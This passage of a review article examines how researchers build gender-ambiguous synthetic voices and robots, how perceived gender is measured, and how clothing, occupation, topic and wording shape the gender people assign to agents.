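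In outline, Torre and colleagues trained a system on large collections of masculine and feminine speech, averaged the speaker embeddings to build voices, and used automatic gender recognition to check that the results were hard to classify. One of these voices was among the three that listeners in De Cet and colleagues' study found most ambiguous.

Yu and colleagues used a related method for their "gender-free" robot voice in 2022. They trained one part of their system to extract a gender embedding from male and female speech, combined the male and female embeddings by a rule, and passed the result to the speech synthesiser. When they plotted the embeddings, the gender-free ones fell between the male and female clusters, but they did not test the voice with listeners.

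A plot like that is weak evidence, because a voice whose embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) is halfway between two others may not sound halfway between them. In *Generating Multilingual Gender-Ambiguous Text-to-Speech Voices*, Markopoulos, Maniati and colleagues (2022) averaged the embeddings of all 1,196 speakers in their system, who included similar numbers of men and women in each language. Listeners tended to hear the resulting voice as male.

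### Sampling speakers who don't exist

Markopoulos and colleagues at Samsung used that average voice as a baseline and tried to improve on it. Their system had learned from 1,391 hours of speech in English, Korean, Spanish, German and French, and represented each speaker by 256 numbers. Gender affected many of these numbers at once, so they applied principal component analysis, a standard technique that rearranges data so that the first few numbers capture as much of the variation as possible. The first two numbers then carried most of the information about gender. On a plot of those two numbers, men and women formed two clusters, and a straight line could separate nearly all the men from the women.

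The researchers wanted points near the border that were also close to real speakers, since software tends to produce poor speech when it is far from anything in its training data. They estimated how densely male speakers (P_m) and female speakers (P_f) filled each part of the map, and gave every point a score:

score = (smaller of P_m and P_f)² / (larger of P_m and P_f)

If both densities are 0.4, the score is 0.4. If one is 0.8 and the other 0.1, the score is about 0.01, because the point lies deep in one cloud. If both are 0.01, the score is also 0.01, because hardly anyone speaks like that. The researchers followed the ridge of highest scores across the map and picked five points along it.

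Each point fixed only two of the 256 numbers. The researchers filled in the rest in two ways, which gave them ten new voices. The first method set every other number to the average for all speakers. The second blended the numbers of the nearest man and the nearest woman, giving more weight to the closer one. It used the same mixing formula as before, with a = d_m / (d_m + d_f), where d_m and d_f are the distances from the point to the man and to the woman.

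More than a hundred listeners then rated the voices on a five-point scale from "certainly male" to "certainly female". Five of the ten new voices scored closer to the middle than the baseline. Three sounded male and one sounded female. The order of the voices from most male to most female was almost the same for men and women and across all five languages.

This method can fail. Listeners heard the voice from one point on the map as probably female when the researchers used averages for the remaining numbers, and as male when the researchers blended two neighbours. The numbers that were supposed to describe everything else also carried information about gender. The method therefore produces candidate voices, which people still have to check by listening.

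The two most ambiguous voices sounded about as natural as the baseline or better. All the artificial voices scored well below human recordings, but software has improved so much since 2022 that these scores are a poor guide to what the method could do now.

Székely and Hope raise a different objection, that voices made by mixing those of cisgender men and women probably lack the cues gender-expansive people use. Better software alone won't fix this, because a mixed voice could be perfectly ambiguous and still not sound like anyone in that community.

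### How Sam was built

Sam's makers, Accenture Labs and CereProc, put non-binary speech into the voice itself. CereProc said in its announcement that such a voice also required modelling the vocal tract. *"Sam", the Non-Binary Voice Assistant* (2021) describes the steps. It is the project's entry in a directory run by IRCAI, a research centre under UNESCO's auspices.

A voice actor who identified as female recorded six hours of speech for Sam. The team lowered the pitch to between the male and female averages and trained an acoustic model on the result. They trained a separate prosody model, which controlled intonation and rhythm, on recordings of a non-binary person who had given permission. This person's pitch was slightly too low, so the team raised it to the same range. When Sam speaks, the prosody model guides the acoustic model, so the sound comes mostly from the actor and the manner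 of speaking from the non-binary speaker.

The industry standard was 30 hours, so the team made up for having only six by starting from "average" models built from the voices of dozens of men and women. They balanced the men and women so that the typical pitch and vocal tract length fell between the male and female ranges. They also added recordings of non-binary, transgender and intersex people to these models.

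Twenty-six non-binary people then listened to early versions of the voice and rated how non-binary each one sounded, how natural it was, and how comfortable they would be with it representing non-binary people. They could also comment in their own words. The team revised the voice and put the same questions to 25 others. IRCAI's entry says this feedback shaped Sam's sound "significantly". The survey of 1,010 people came later.

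Two surveys of about 25 people can reveal that a voice is irritating or sounds like a caricature, but they can't show that a voice represents non-binary people in general. The makers didn't think any voice could. They wrote in their entry that non-binary speech combines male and female patterns in different ways and that there is "no one non-binary voice".

### Adjustable voices and newer software

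Székely and Hope took that idea further in 2024 by building a set of adjustable voices instead of one. They used recordings of 14 gender-expansive speakers, who each read 400 sentences. The speakers' estimated vocal tract lengths ranged from 14.0 to 17.3 cm.

The researchers used existing speaker-recognition software to compute an embedding for each speaker. They separated out the part that vocal tract length could predict and reduced the rest to eight numbers. This gave each voice nine controls, one for vocal tract length and eight with no meaning chosen in advance. None of the controls ran from male to female. Because they had so little speech, the researchers did not train a system from scratch. They retrained a gender-ambiguous voice model, which had already been trained on 20 hours of audio, on the new speakers.

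Changing the control for vocal tract length shifted the measured length in the output in the same direction for all 14 voices, though by different amounts. The control had a scale from −1 to 1, and moving it by up to 0.5 caused no significant loss of quality, as estimated by software. Moving another control at the same time lowered that limit to about 0.33. Three non-binary people who tried the system agreed that one of the unnamed controls changed breathiness and another hoarseness.

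The system can directly change how long a speaker's vocal tract sounds, the kind of cue that Hope and Lilley's gender-expansive listeners needed. It therefore fits the research on listeners better than pitch shifting does, but only three people tested it, too few to show that it produces more convincing voices.

Since 2025, designers have been able to skip much of this engineering by cloning a voice or describing one in writing. Both are quicker than the methods above but give the designer less control. A prompt for "a voice that sounds neither male nor female" doesn't specify pitch, vocal tract length or speaking style, so the software sets all three. The older methods let researchers change one feature while keeping the others fixed, which is still the only way to find out which feature made the difference.

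### Four ambiguous voices compared

To look for acoustic features that ambiguous voices share, De Cet and colleagues asked the developers of the voices in their review for samples. They obtained four: Sam, Mini (the voice of a robot called Haksh-E), and two voices from Torre and colleagues. Torre's Can_1 is the lowered Amazon voice, and Can_2 comes from averaged embeddings. All four spoke the same two sentences, in which a robot introduced itself as a tour guide.

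| Voice | Average pitch (Hz) | Variation in pitch (Hz) | First harmonic minus second (dB) | Harmonics-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can_1 | 138 | 12 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| Sam | 143 | 14 | 6.5 | 15.9 |
| Can_2 | 158 | 35 | 2.7 | 12.0 |
| Mini | 249 | 22 | 3.7 | 17.7 |

Pitch variation is the standard deviation of the pitch, or how much it moves around its average. The difference between the first two harmonics, the lowest components of a voiced sound, tends to be larger in breathy voices. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the regular part of the sound with the noise in it, so a low value means a breathier or harsher voice.

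There is evidently more than one way to make an ambiguous voice. In the reviewers' pilot study, the 180 British listeners rated Can_1, Can_2 and Sam as more ambiguous than Mini, with no significant difference between the three. Their makers used three different methods, and the voices also differ acoustically. Can_2's pitch varied almost three times as much as Can_1's, and its first two harmonics were much closer in strength.

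The three voices all have a pitch between 138 and 158 Hz, while Mini's is well up in the feminine range. A middling pitch seems to help, but James shows that it isn't enough. Nor does the pitch have to fall within the strict overlap of 145 to 165 Hz, since Can_1 and Sam are slightly below it. The reviewers suggest a wider target of 125 to 185 Hz. *Hearing Ambiguity* lists another voice, Blue, at 174 Hz in one place and 197 Hz in another, and Blue was not among the three most ambiguous.

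The reviewers also drew on advice from voice teachers who help people sound more androgynous by working on pitch, resonance, vocal weight (how heavy or light a voice sounds) and prosody. On that basis, they labelled Sam's resonance feminine and its weight masculine, and Can_2's the reverse. They labelled both qualities feminine for Can_1 and masculine for Mini, so no two voices had the same combination.

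These labels are less reliable than the measurements. The reviewers inferred resonance from the difference between the first two harmonics, which they describe as a measure often associated with breathiness. They give typical values of 0 to 5 dB for feminine voices and −5 to 0 dB for masculine ones, so Can_2 and Mini count as masculine only in comparison with the other two. Formants measure resonance more directly, but the reviewers did not report them. Only four of the 180 listeners were non-binary, so the pilot had too few to tell whether gender-expansive listeners would have picked the same three voices.

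### Few voices that others can use

Most of the voices in this research are not available to anyone else. Only three of the 36 papers in De Cet and colleagues' review stated that their voice was open source. Ten used voices that were not open source, such as Amazon's or Siri's, and 23 didn't say. Most studies used the voice only as a tool for some other purpose, so the researchers had little reason to publish it, and companies often forbid users to redistribute commercial voices.

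Other researchers can't repeat an experiment with a voice they can't obtain, or check whether gender-expansive people agree that it sounds ambiguous. De Cet and colleagues have since set up a public repository for the open voices they found.

Sam is the best documented of these voices. Accenture Labs' *Sam, the Non-Binary TTS Voice* provides the recordings and transcripts and describes the process, so that others can build their own voices from the same material. However, the high-quality version of Sam requires a licence from CereProc.

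## How can perceived gender be measured without forcing a choice between male and female?

People who perceive a voice or a robot as both masculine and feminine, or as neither, can't report that if the only answers are "male" and "female". Many researchers have not asked participants about perceived gender at all.

### Checking what people perceived

A manipulation check tests whether participants perceived what the experimenter intended. If people stereotype a robot with a "neutral" voice as much as one with a female voice, an experimenter without a check can't tell whether neutral voices fail to reduce stereotyping or participants heard the neutral voice as a woman's.

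In the 36 papers that De Cet and colleagues reviewed, 28 teams evaluated the agent, but only 13 evaluated its voice, and not all of those measured perceived gender. Christiansen and colleagues, for example, asked whether a robot's "gender-neutral" voice was distracting or helpful, which doesn't show how people perceived its gender.

Researchers check somewhat more often whether people perceive the intended gender in studies of humanlike robots. Of the 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review, 19 tested this statistically, three asked participants but ran no test, and 13 did neither. Most of the tests confirmed the intended gender. Those that partly failed to confirm it all involved a neutral robot, a robot with mixed cues or an altered voice. In one of these tests, participants rated a robot without gender cues as more male than the robot that was meant to seem male.

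So the check matters most for neutral designs, and researchers often skipped it for them. Four of the papers included a robot described as neutral, but only one tested that description statistically. That paper found no significant difference between the neutral face and the male one. Similarly, in *Designing Robot Identity* (Dennler, Kian and colleagues, 2024), participants rated Quori, a humanoid designed to look gender-neutral, about as feminine undressed as in feminine clothes.

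### Choosing between male and female

The simplest method is to have listeners choose between "male" and "female". This shows whether they agree, but not how sure they are. A 58 to 42 split, like the one for Tolmeijer and colleagues' lowered voice, could come from listeners who were confident but disagreed, or from listeners who were guessing.

Asking listeners how confident they are in their judgments helps distinguish disagreement between listeners from uncertainty within each one. Koutsogiannaki and colleagues' listeners disagreed more about the gender of the restyled male voices but were no less confident, so individual listeners don't seem to have found those voices more ambiguous.

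Some researchers add a third answer. Sandygulova and O'Hare let children answer "male", "female" or "not sure" when asked about a robot's gender. But a child who was sure that the robot had no gender would also have had to pick "not sure". Powers and Kiesler asked people to suggest a name for their robot and inferred its gender from the name. This avoids asking about gender directly, but it still pushes people towards male or female because most familiar names are men's or women's.

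### One scale from masculine to feminine

Many researchers use a single scale with masculine at one end and feminine at the other, and report the average. If 100 people rate two voices from 1 (masculine) to 5 (feminine), voice A could get 50 ratings of 1 and 50 of 5, while voice B gets 100 ratings of 3. Both voices average 3, so the average doesn't show that listeners disagreed about A but all placed B in the middle.

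The standard deviation separates the two:

standard deviation = √(average of (answer − mean)²)

Every answer for voice A is two points from the mean, so its standard deviation is 2. For voice B it is 0.

A pilot study at the University of Luxembourg, reported in *Exploring Human's Gender Perception and Bias toward Non-Humanoid Robots* (2023), has a milder version of this problem. Thirty people rated voices and designs for Spot, a four-legged robot, from 1 (feminine) to 5 (masculine). The "neutral" voice and the dog-shaped design both averaged 3.2, but people agreed less about the voice (standard deviation 1.2) than about the design (0.8). They agreed far more about the male and female voices (0.4 and 0.3).

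Different sets of answers can have the same mean and even the same standard deviation. If 20 people choose each of the five points, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. If 25 people choose 1, 50 choose 3 and 25 choose 5, both figures are the same. Researchers therefore need to publish how many people gave each answer.

Outside the laboratory, people also infer ambiguity from disagreement between listeners. Fujii and colleagues (2025) note that some people have labelled ChatGPT's Japanese "Breeze" voice feminine and others masculine, and take this as a sign that it may be neutral or ambiguous. It may be, but the same disagreement could arise if each person was certain of their own label.

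### Does an "ambiguous" midpoint solve this?

De Cet and colleagues propose a standard five-point scale from "masculine" to "feminine", with the midpoint labelled "ambiguous". They would tell participants that "ambiguous" means a blend of masculine and feminine characteristics. They describe the scale as preliminary and say it still needs validation.

One way to test the idea is to imagine four audiences of 100 people and work out how each would answer on different instruments. On the separate scales, 1 means "not at all" and 5 means "very".

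| What the audience hears | Forced choice | Proposed scale | Separate masculine and feminine scales | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half hear a man, half hear a woman | 50 to 50 | 50 at each end | Half answer 5 and 1, half answer 1 and 5 | 50 "masculine", 50 "feminine" |
| All hear both | About 50 to 50 | All at the midpoint | High on both | "Both" |
| All hear neither | About 50 to 50 | Probably all at the midpoint | Low on both | "Neither" |
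| Nobody can tell | About 50 to 50 | Probably all at the midpoint | Perhaps the middle of both | No suitable answer |

The forced-choice column assumes that people who can't decide guess evenly, which is generous, since they may guess "male" more often.

If researchers publish the full counts, the proposed scale can distinguish a divided audience from one that hears both genders, hears neither or is unsure. But it can't distinguish those last three from each other. The midpoint's definition fits only people who hear a blend, yet the midpoint is also the best option available to people who hear no gender or can't decide.

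The reviewers had criticised earlier questionnaires for offering answers such as "unsure", "both" and "neither" but no specific category for ambiguity. Their own scale adds that category but no longer distinguishes between those answers. Their pilot with 180 people handled this better because listeners rated separately whether each voice sounded feminine, masculine and ambiguous, although the review reports results only for "ambiguous".

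Changing the label to "non-binary" would be worse, because it would place non-binary people halfway between men and women. In *Queer, Nonbinary, or Ambiguous*, De Cet, Hope and Torre (2026) advise when to call a voice "ambiguous" and when "nonbinary" or "queer" is preferable.

### Rating masculinity and femininity separately

Separate scales for masculinity and femininity, like the ones Hope and Lilley used, distinguish "both" from "neither". *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2022) used two seven-point scales from the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, an established questionnaire, so that people could rate a robot as androgynous or as having no gender.

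Separate scales for masculinity and femininity are useful only if people don't treat the two as opposites. Dennler and colleagues asked 65 people to rate six Amazon voices at various pitches on both scales. They reversed the masculinity scores and calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic close to 1 when answers to different questions rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.97, so the two questions gave almost the same information. It was 0.73 for 93 people who saw pictures of a robot, most of which showed it in clothes, and 0.53 for 273 people who watched videos of it speaking and working.

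That makes a fair case for a single scale when people hear only a voice. But Amazon had made all six voices as either men's or women's, and clear cases at both ends raise alpha however people rate the voices in between. The researchers then averaged the two ratings, so a listener who heard both genders strongly would get the same score, zero, as one who heard neither.

Listeners may also have mirrored their answers because they gave both ratings for the same voice. The experiment in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) avoids this. Participants rated how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a certain physical attribute, and each participant rated a given attribute for only one of the three. As a result, researchers can't see whether the same participant associates an attribute with several genders.

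Another option is a separate scale for neutrality. In *The Shape of Our Bias*, 153 people rated humanlike robots for femininity, masculinity and gender neutrality. Perugia, Guidi and colleagues (2022) published the scores for 251 robots as the ROBO-GAP dataset, so other researchers can look up how people saw a robot before calling it neutral.

### "Both", "neither" and people's own words

Multiple-choice answers can directly separate voices that people hear as both masculine and feminine from voices they hear as neither. In *Kawaii Game Vocalics*, Seaborn, Nam and Rogers (2023) played 18 voices of Japanese video-game characters to 157 people, who could answer "feminine", "masculine", "aspects of both" or "neither", or write their own answer. For Kirby, a round pink creature, 51% chose "both", while 69% chose "neither" for Luma, a small star.

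Whether listeners chose "both" or "neither" was also related to other judgments, such as how cute a voice sounded. Out of five, the voices they mostly put under "both" averaged 3.4 for cuteness and those under "neither" averaged 2.7, a gap almost as wide as the one between feminine voices (3.8) and masculine ones (3.0). Researchers who merged the two categories would have missed this gap. De Cet and colleagues merge them when they describe this study, counting either answer as ambiguity.

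Only two voices fell under "neither", and most listeners also heard both as ageless, so something other than gender may explain the low ratings. Categories also don't show how strongly listeners perceived a gender or how sure they were. Almost half the listeners did not choose "both" for Kirby, and no listener could choose "unsure".

Free descriptions can reveal answers that researchers didn't think to offer. Dennler and colleagues asked listeners to describe each voice in a sentence or two. Many used the word "robotic" for the voice the team later chose, although nobody had told them it was for a robot. One listener heard "a robot who was programmed to sound like an average American educated male", a description that no tick-box in these studies covers. But people who don't mention gender may still have noticed it, and someone has to read and sort every answer.

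Ross and colleagues had listeners choose three adjectives from a list. They wanted to collect many comparable judgments without tiring them, and to avoid rating scales, which people use differently. They added words that participants had typed in during pilot tests, so the list did not come only from the researchers.

Asking listeners how masculine the voice sounds, how feminine it sounds, and how sure they are would separate all four audiences in the table. A comment box would capture some of what these three questions miss.

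### Four robots and more than two genders

Seaborn, Pennefather and Kotani combined a scale with categories in *Exploring Gender-Expansive Categorization Options for Robots* (2022). They showed 55 people in the United States pictures of four American robots, first together and then one at a time in random order. Cody is an industrial robot, CHARLI a mechanical humanoid, Bandit a humanoid with simplified features, and Diego-san a lifelike child.

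Participants could rate each robot on a five-point scale from masculine (1) to feminine (5), with "neutral" at the centre, or they could answer that it had a gender specific to robots or no gender. They also rated its age and how humanlike it was.

| Robot | Humanlikeness (1–5) | Placed on the scale | "Robotic" gender | No gender | Average on the scale | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
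| Cody | 1.2 | 19 | 31 | 5 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| CHARLI | 1.6 | 32 | 16 | 7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Bandit | 2.2 | 42 | 7 | 6 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Diego-san | 3.5 | 52 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The extra answers made a large difference for Cody. Its average of 1.9 is clearly masculine, but only 19 of the 55 people gave a rating on the scale. If the researchers had offered only the scale, the other 36 would also have had to place Cody between masculine and feminine, and the result would have hidden that most of them had another answer in mind.

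People used the human scale more often for more humanlike robots. Almost everyone placed Diego-san, a childlike robot, on the scale, usually at the masculine end, although the researchers had expected people to see a childlike robot as genderless. Participants did not know its name. The researchers suggest that people may treat "male" as the default, or may have taken the robot's checked shirt as a cue.

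Bandit was the only robot whose average rating fell near the middle, and the researchers interpreted it as ambiguous. They admitted that their response options couldn't show whether people saw it as neutral, as a blend of male and female, or as impossible to place. This is the same weakness as in De Cet and colleagues' scale, with "neutral" on the midpoint instead of "ambiguous".

The paper also reports that the middle half of the answers spanned three points for both Bandit and Diego-san. That can't be right for Diego-san, whose average of 1.3 is too low for a spread that wide, so the standard deviations are a safer guide to how much the answers varied.

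This small pilot shows that people will use wider options when they have them. All 55 participants identified as men or women, so the demand for such options does not come only from non-binary people. However, the pilot used only four pictures, and the survey software did not let participants write in another gender.

### Who took part

Few non-binary people have taken part in this research. The 35 papers Perugia and Lisy reviewed had 3,902 participants in total, and none of the papers reported any non-binary participants.

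De Cet and colleagues conclude that only 7 of 14 voice studies let participants give a gender other than male or female. Of the 13 papers in their participant table, six show a wider option, four show only men and women, and three don't report gender. The share without a wider option is about half only if it includes the three papers that don't report gender. Apart from the study of Sam, which deliberately recruited non-binary people, the table lists only three non-binary or genderqueer participants.

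Hope and Lilley found that gender-expansive listeners rely on different cues, and non-binary participants in *Hearing Ambiguity* judged ambiguous voices more negatively. A sample with only two or three such listeners is too small to reveal these differences, which weakens any claim that a voice is ambiguous in general.

Questions about participants' own gender can merge answers too. The robot pilot combined "prefer not to say" and "another gender" into one option, so the researchers could not have distinguished people who declined to answer from people whose gender wasn't listed. *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), a study of non-binary people who use speech-generating devices, let participants tick several genders and add their own description. All three participants ticked more than one. One chose man, nonbinary, genderqueer and genderfluid, and another added "neuroqueer", a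 term few researchers would have listed.

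## Do bodies, clothes, jobs and wording give an agent a gender anyway?

Voice is only one cue people use to give an agent a gender. *Operationalizing Perceptions of Agent Gender* (Seaborn, Steeds and colleagues, 2026) also lists faces, body shapes, makeup, clothing, movement, names, occupations and pronouns. Even a cue as small as hair length can be enough. *Navigating Gender Sensitivity in Robot Design* (Weiss, Zauchner and colleagues) describes an experiment by Eyssel and Hegel in which 60 students saw a robot with either short or chin-length hair. The students took the short-haired robot for male and the longer-haired one for female, and matched each to stereotypical work, such as repairing equipment for the male robot and helping around the house for the female one.

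People may give an agent a gender without mentioning gender. Weiss and colleagues ran workshops in which older people tried three commercial robots and assistants. The participants rarely brought up gender directly, but it came through in their comments on a device's looks, voice, name and tasks.

A designer who makes an agent's voice ambiguous leaves many other cues in place, and these may then matter more. Sutton, whose argument Mooshammer and Etzrodt set out to test, pointed out that speech always has a topic. She predicted that listeners who can't tell a voice's gender will infer it from that topic. Research on faces gives the idea some support. Freeman and colleagues showed people faces that mixed Asian and white features, and viewers were more likely to see a face as Asian in front of a typical Chinese scene and as white in front of an American one.

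A simple model shows why this could happen. Score each cue from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and suppose that people add the cues up, giving some more weight (w) than others:

perceived gender = (w_v × voice) + (w_a × appearance) + (w_j × job)

In an invented example, voice, clothes and job have weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with feminine cues counted as positive and masculine cues as negative. A robot with a feminine voice, masculine clothes and a stereotypically male job scores 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, which is slightly feminine. If the voice is ambiguous instead, it scores 0 and the total falls to −0.4, so the same clothes and job now give the robot a masculine score.

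### Voice, clothes and job on one robot

Dennler and colleagues tested these cues separately and then together, in three online studies in the United States. In the first, 65 people rated six Amazon voices, each shifted at random by up to three semitones. Only one voice, Kendra, changed significantly in perceived gender with pitch. On a scale from −3 (masculine) to 3 (feminine), Kendra averaged −1.0 at 116 to 128 Hz, 0.8 at 128 to 143 Hz and 2.3 at 143 to 164 Hz. Pitch alone was again a poor guide to perceived gender. At 125 Hz, listeners heard three of the six voices as masculine, two as ambiguous and one as feminine.

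For the second study, the researchers sewed clothes for Quori, a humanoid robot. The masculine outfits had padded shoulders and arms, pointed collars and a tie. The feminine ones had narrower shoulders, curved collars and a soft bow. Both sets used the same fabrics so that neither would look more expensive. The researchers also gave the feminine version larger eyes, thinner eyebrows and redder lips, so the study did not test the effect of clothes alone.

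When 93 people compared pictures of the robot, 86 chose the masculine outfit as the most masculine, both for a medical professional and for a hotel receptionist. They split over the most feminine option. For the receptionist, 40 chose the feminine outfit and 51 chose the robot without clothes, which participants described as slim and curved.

The third study tested conflicting gender cues. Each of 273 people watched two 90-second videos, one in which Quori examined a patient and one in which it changed a hotel guest's booking. Quori spoke in Kendra's voice at a feminine, ambiguous or masculine pitch, and wore feminine clothes, masculine clothes or no clothes.

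Voice mattered far more than appearance. It accounted for about 25% of the variation in femininity ratings for the medical robot and 35% for the receptionist, after setting aside the variation due to other factors. Appearance accounted for only about 4% for the medical robot (calculated from the published test statistics), and had no significant overall effect on the receptionist's femininity ratings or on how masculine either robot seemed. The clothes had clearly changed the robot's perceived gender in a picture, but they made little difference once it spoke.

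The comparison somewhat favored voice over clothing, because the researchers had picked the voice whose perceived gender changed most with pitch and had deliberately kept the clothes subtle. More flamboyant clothes might have had a stronger effect. The result also comes from a single robot body.

The other cues had more influence when the voice was ambiguous. With such a voice, work clothes shifted Quori's perceived gender towards the stereotype for the job, whether the clothes were masculine or feminine. The medical robot seemed more masculine and less feminine, and the receptionist seemed less masculine. Dennler and colleagues conclude that androgyny does not solve the problem of stereotyping and may even encourage it.

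The effects behind that conclusion were small, explaining 4% to 5% of the variation. Part of them may have come from covering the robot's body, since Quori looked feminine unclothed and any clothes might have made it look less feminine by hiding its curves. But that can't explain why clothes moved the masculinity ratings in different directions for the two jobs. The job seems to have mattered there, though people could have been responding to either the occupation or the robot's status, because the medical robot gave instructions and the receptionist took them.

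Other researchers have also found that a job can give a robot a gender. De Cet cites an experiment by Aşkın and colleagues in which stereotypically gendered tasks led people to assign a gender to an otherwise neutral robot.

In Dennler and colleagues' videos, robots whose voice and clothes suggested different genders got much the same ratings for warmth, competence and discomfort as robots whose cues matched. Designers sometimes avoid mixing masculine and feminine cues for fear of making a robot eerie. The robot's job affected the ratings more, and participants rated the receptionist as warmer, more competent and less discomforting than the medical professional.

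### Adding an ambiguous voice to a gendered robot

An ambiguous voice can also weaken the gender cues from a robot's body and occupation. Torre, Lagerstedt and colleagues (2023), in *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?*, showed 111 people videos of robots whose bodies and occupations matched or clashed with gender stereotypes. They found evidence that people gendered robots with stereotypically masculine or feminine attributes less when the robots had an ambiguous voice. According to De Cet's summary of the study, the voice didn't make the robots more uncanny or less trusted.

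In the weighted sum, this result is compatible with Dennler and colleagues' finding that people gendered a robot with an ambiguous voice by its job, if the weights of the available cues always add up to 1. When a robot with a masculine body and a masculine job is silent, those two cues have weights of 0.5 each, and the score is −1. Adding an ambiguous voice reduces their weights to 0.2 each and changes the score to −0.4, which is less masculine but still on the masculine side. Torre and colleagues measured how much the voice weakened the gendering. Dennler and colleagues compared only robots with the ambiguous voice, so their results show only the direction of the other cues' effect.

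Gender cues can interact, so their effects do not simply add up. For the receptionist robot, the effect of appearance, including clothes, on masculinity ratings depended on which voice people heard.

According to De Cet, Torre and colleagues' experiment compared robots with and without the ambiguous voice. If so, it can't show that the ambiguity itself helped, because a woman's voice might have offset a masculine body just as well by contradicting it.

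### Drawing and building a robot from its voice

In *Sketching Robots*, De Cet, Sturdee and colleagues (2025) asked people to draw robots rather than rate them, because rating scales direct people's attention to what is being measured. Each of 180 participants heard one voice describe a robot's job and had 10 to 15 minutes to sketch the robot they imagined. The jobs, which included security guard, secretary and tour guide, came from an earlier test of which occupations people associate with men, women or neither. The researchers examined the drawings for gender cues such as hair, clothing and body shape, and asked participants whether they had a gender in mind while drawing.

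The ambiguous voice, Sam, described all three kinds of job, but the female voice described only the feminine one and the male voice only the masculine one. According to De Cet, the sketches for the female voice were all feminine and those for the male voice were all masculine. Most sketches for Sam looked neutral or mixed feminine and masculine features. One robot with a stereotypically feminine job, for example, looked generally feminine but had a beard, a strong jaw and a man's suit.

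People heard the same feminine job described by a female voice and by Sam, so the difference between those two groups of drawings must come from the voice. The study never paired an obviously male or female voice with a conflicting job, such as a man's voice describing the secretary, so the drawings can't show whether a strongly stereotyped job can ever outweigh such a voice.

Sam did not remove gender completely. Several people still drew or described a male robot after hearing Sam describe the gender-neutral job, tour guide.

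In a follow-up study, *From Voice to Form* (De Cet, Hashmati and colleagues, 2026), 45 people heard the robot introduce itself as a tour guide in a masculine, feminine or ambiguous voice, then assembled it from a kit of heads, torsos and limbs. The researchers had modelled these parts on the earlier sketches. Some were masculine, some feminine and some neutral, and they ranged from human-like to machine-like.

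The three groups rated their finished robots similarly, but the robots differed. People who had heard the masculine voice used more masculine parts, and those who had heard the feminine voice used more feminine ones. The ambiguous voice led to fewer gendered parts overall and to more machine-like or hybrid robots. Judging by the questionnaire alone, the voice would have seemed to have no effect, which is a good reason to look at what people make as well.

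De Cet argues that people give up feminine cues more easily than masculine ones, partly because the ambiguous-voice group chose more masculine torsos than the feminine-voice group. That comparison is weak evidence, because almost any voice less feminine than a woman's could produce the same result. Most torsos in the ambiguous-voice group were masculine even though neutral ones were available, which is stronger evidence. But with only 45 people split across three voices, a few different choices could change the pattern.

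The ambiguous voice may also have made the robots less gendered because it sounded more artificial, so people pictured a machine and had less reason to give it a gender. De Cet cites research by Mara and colleagues in which human-like voices led people to imagine robots with noses or hair, while less human-like voices led to more mechanical designs, such as robots with wheels. The 2022 pilot with pictures of four robots fits this explanation, since people placed the more machine-like robots on a scale from masculine to feminine less often. To separate the effect of sounding artificial from that of sounding gender-ambiguous, researchers would need male, female and ambiguous voices that sound equally human.

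### One robot, several genders

The gender people perceive in a robot can vary a lot even when its body stays the same. SoftBank Robotics meant its humanoid robot Pepper to be androgynous in voice and appearance. Mooshammer and Etzrodt collected findings on how people perceived it. In an Irish study, participants who saw Pepper tended to match it with a female voice, while a study in Japan reported that people saw it as a boy. When Bryant and colleagues gave Pepper a voice they had designed to be ambiguous, 64% of 50 participants judged the robot male and 30% judged it neither male nor female. That voice may not have been very ambiguous, because its designers had changed the pitch but ignored the formants.

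Seaborn and colleagues attribute the contrast between Pepper as a "boy" in Japan and a "woman" in the West to the robot's body shape and to marketing that gendered it differently from country to country. Advertising is also a gender cue, and a laboratory study of the robot's voice or shape would miss it.

Researchers can also add a gender cue through their own wording. *What Pronouns for Pepper?*, a critical review by Seaborn and Frank (2022), examines how researchers gender the robot Pepper in their work. Seaborn and colleagues cite it as evidence that experts may prescribe or limit the genders that participants can report, which distorts the results. Calling Pepper "he" in the instructions could also distort them by giving participants an answer before they meet the robot. A review of published papers can show which pronouns researchers used, but showing that the pronouns changed what participants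 perceived would require an experiment that introduced the same Pepper to one group as "he", to another as "she" and to a third by name only.

### Does the topic give a voice its gender?

A voice assistant has little or no body, so Mooshammer and Etzrodt could test Sutton's prediction about topics with few other gender cues present. In May and June 2020, they had 343 German speakers try a new assistant called Kim, which is both a men's and a women's name in Germany. Kim had a male, female or ambiguous voice and gave a short fact about aeroplanes (the stereotypically male topic), love (the female one) or penguins (the neutral one). They made all three voices by changing the pitch and formants of one original, so the speaking style stayed the same.

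Participants rated the voice from 1 (male) to 5 (female), where 3 meant "neither" or "I cannot judge". The male voice averaged 1.2 and the female voice 4.9. The ambiguous voice averaged 2.8, but only 20% of listeners chose 3. Another 46% leaned towards male and 34% towards female, though most of them chose 2 or 4. Q, the "genderless" voice from 2019, did better on a similar scale. Two of its makers said that half of about 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous and the rest split evenly between male and female.

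The topic of the talk did not significantly affect how the 113 people who heard the ambiguous voice rated its gender. Those who heard a talk about love did not reliably hear a woman, although Sutton's argument implies that they should have.

Mooshammer and Etzrodt did find a relationship between ratings of the voice and how gendered each listener considered the topic. People who considered their topic female rated the ambiguous voice about two points further towards female than people who considered theirs male. This accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. The researchers took this as support for Sutton, reasoning that a topic influences people only if they see it as gendered.

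The voice may also have influenced how listeners saw the topic. The researchers assigned the topics at random, but not people's opinions of them, and each listener rated both the voice and the topic after hearing Kim. Someone who heard a woman talking about penguins may have decided that penguins were a slightly feminine subject. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, and it suggests that one short fact on a stereotyped topic has little effect on the gender people hear in a voice. A longer conversation, or an assistant with a real job, might have a larger effect.

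Age had a small effect too, with older listeners hearing the ambiguous voice as more female. Listeners' gender and their beliefs about men's and women's tasks made no significant difference.

### When there is only text

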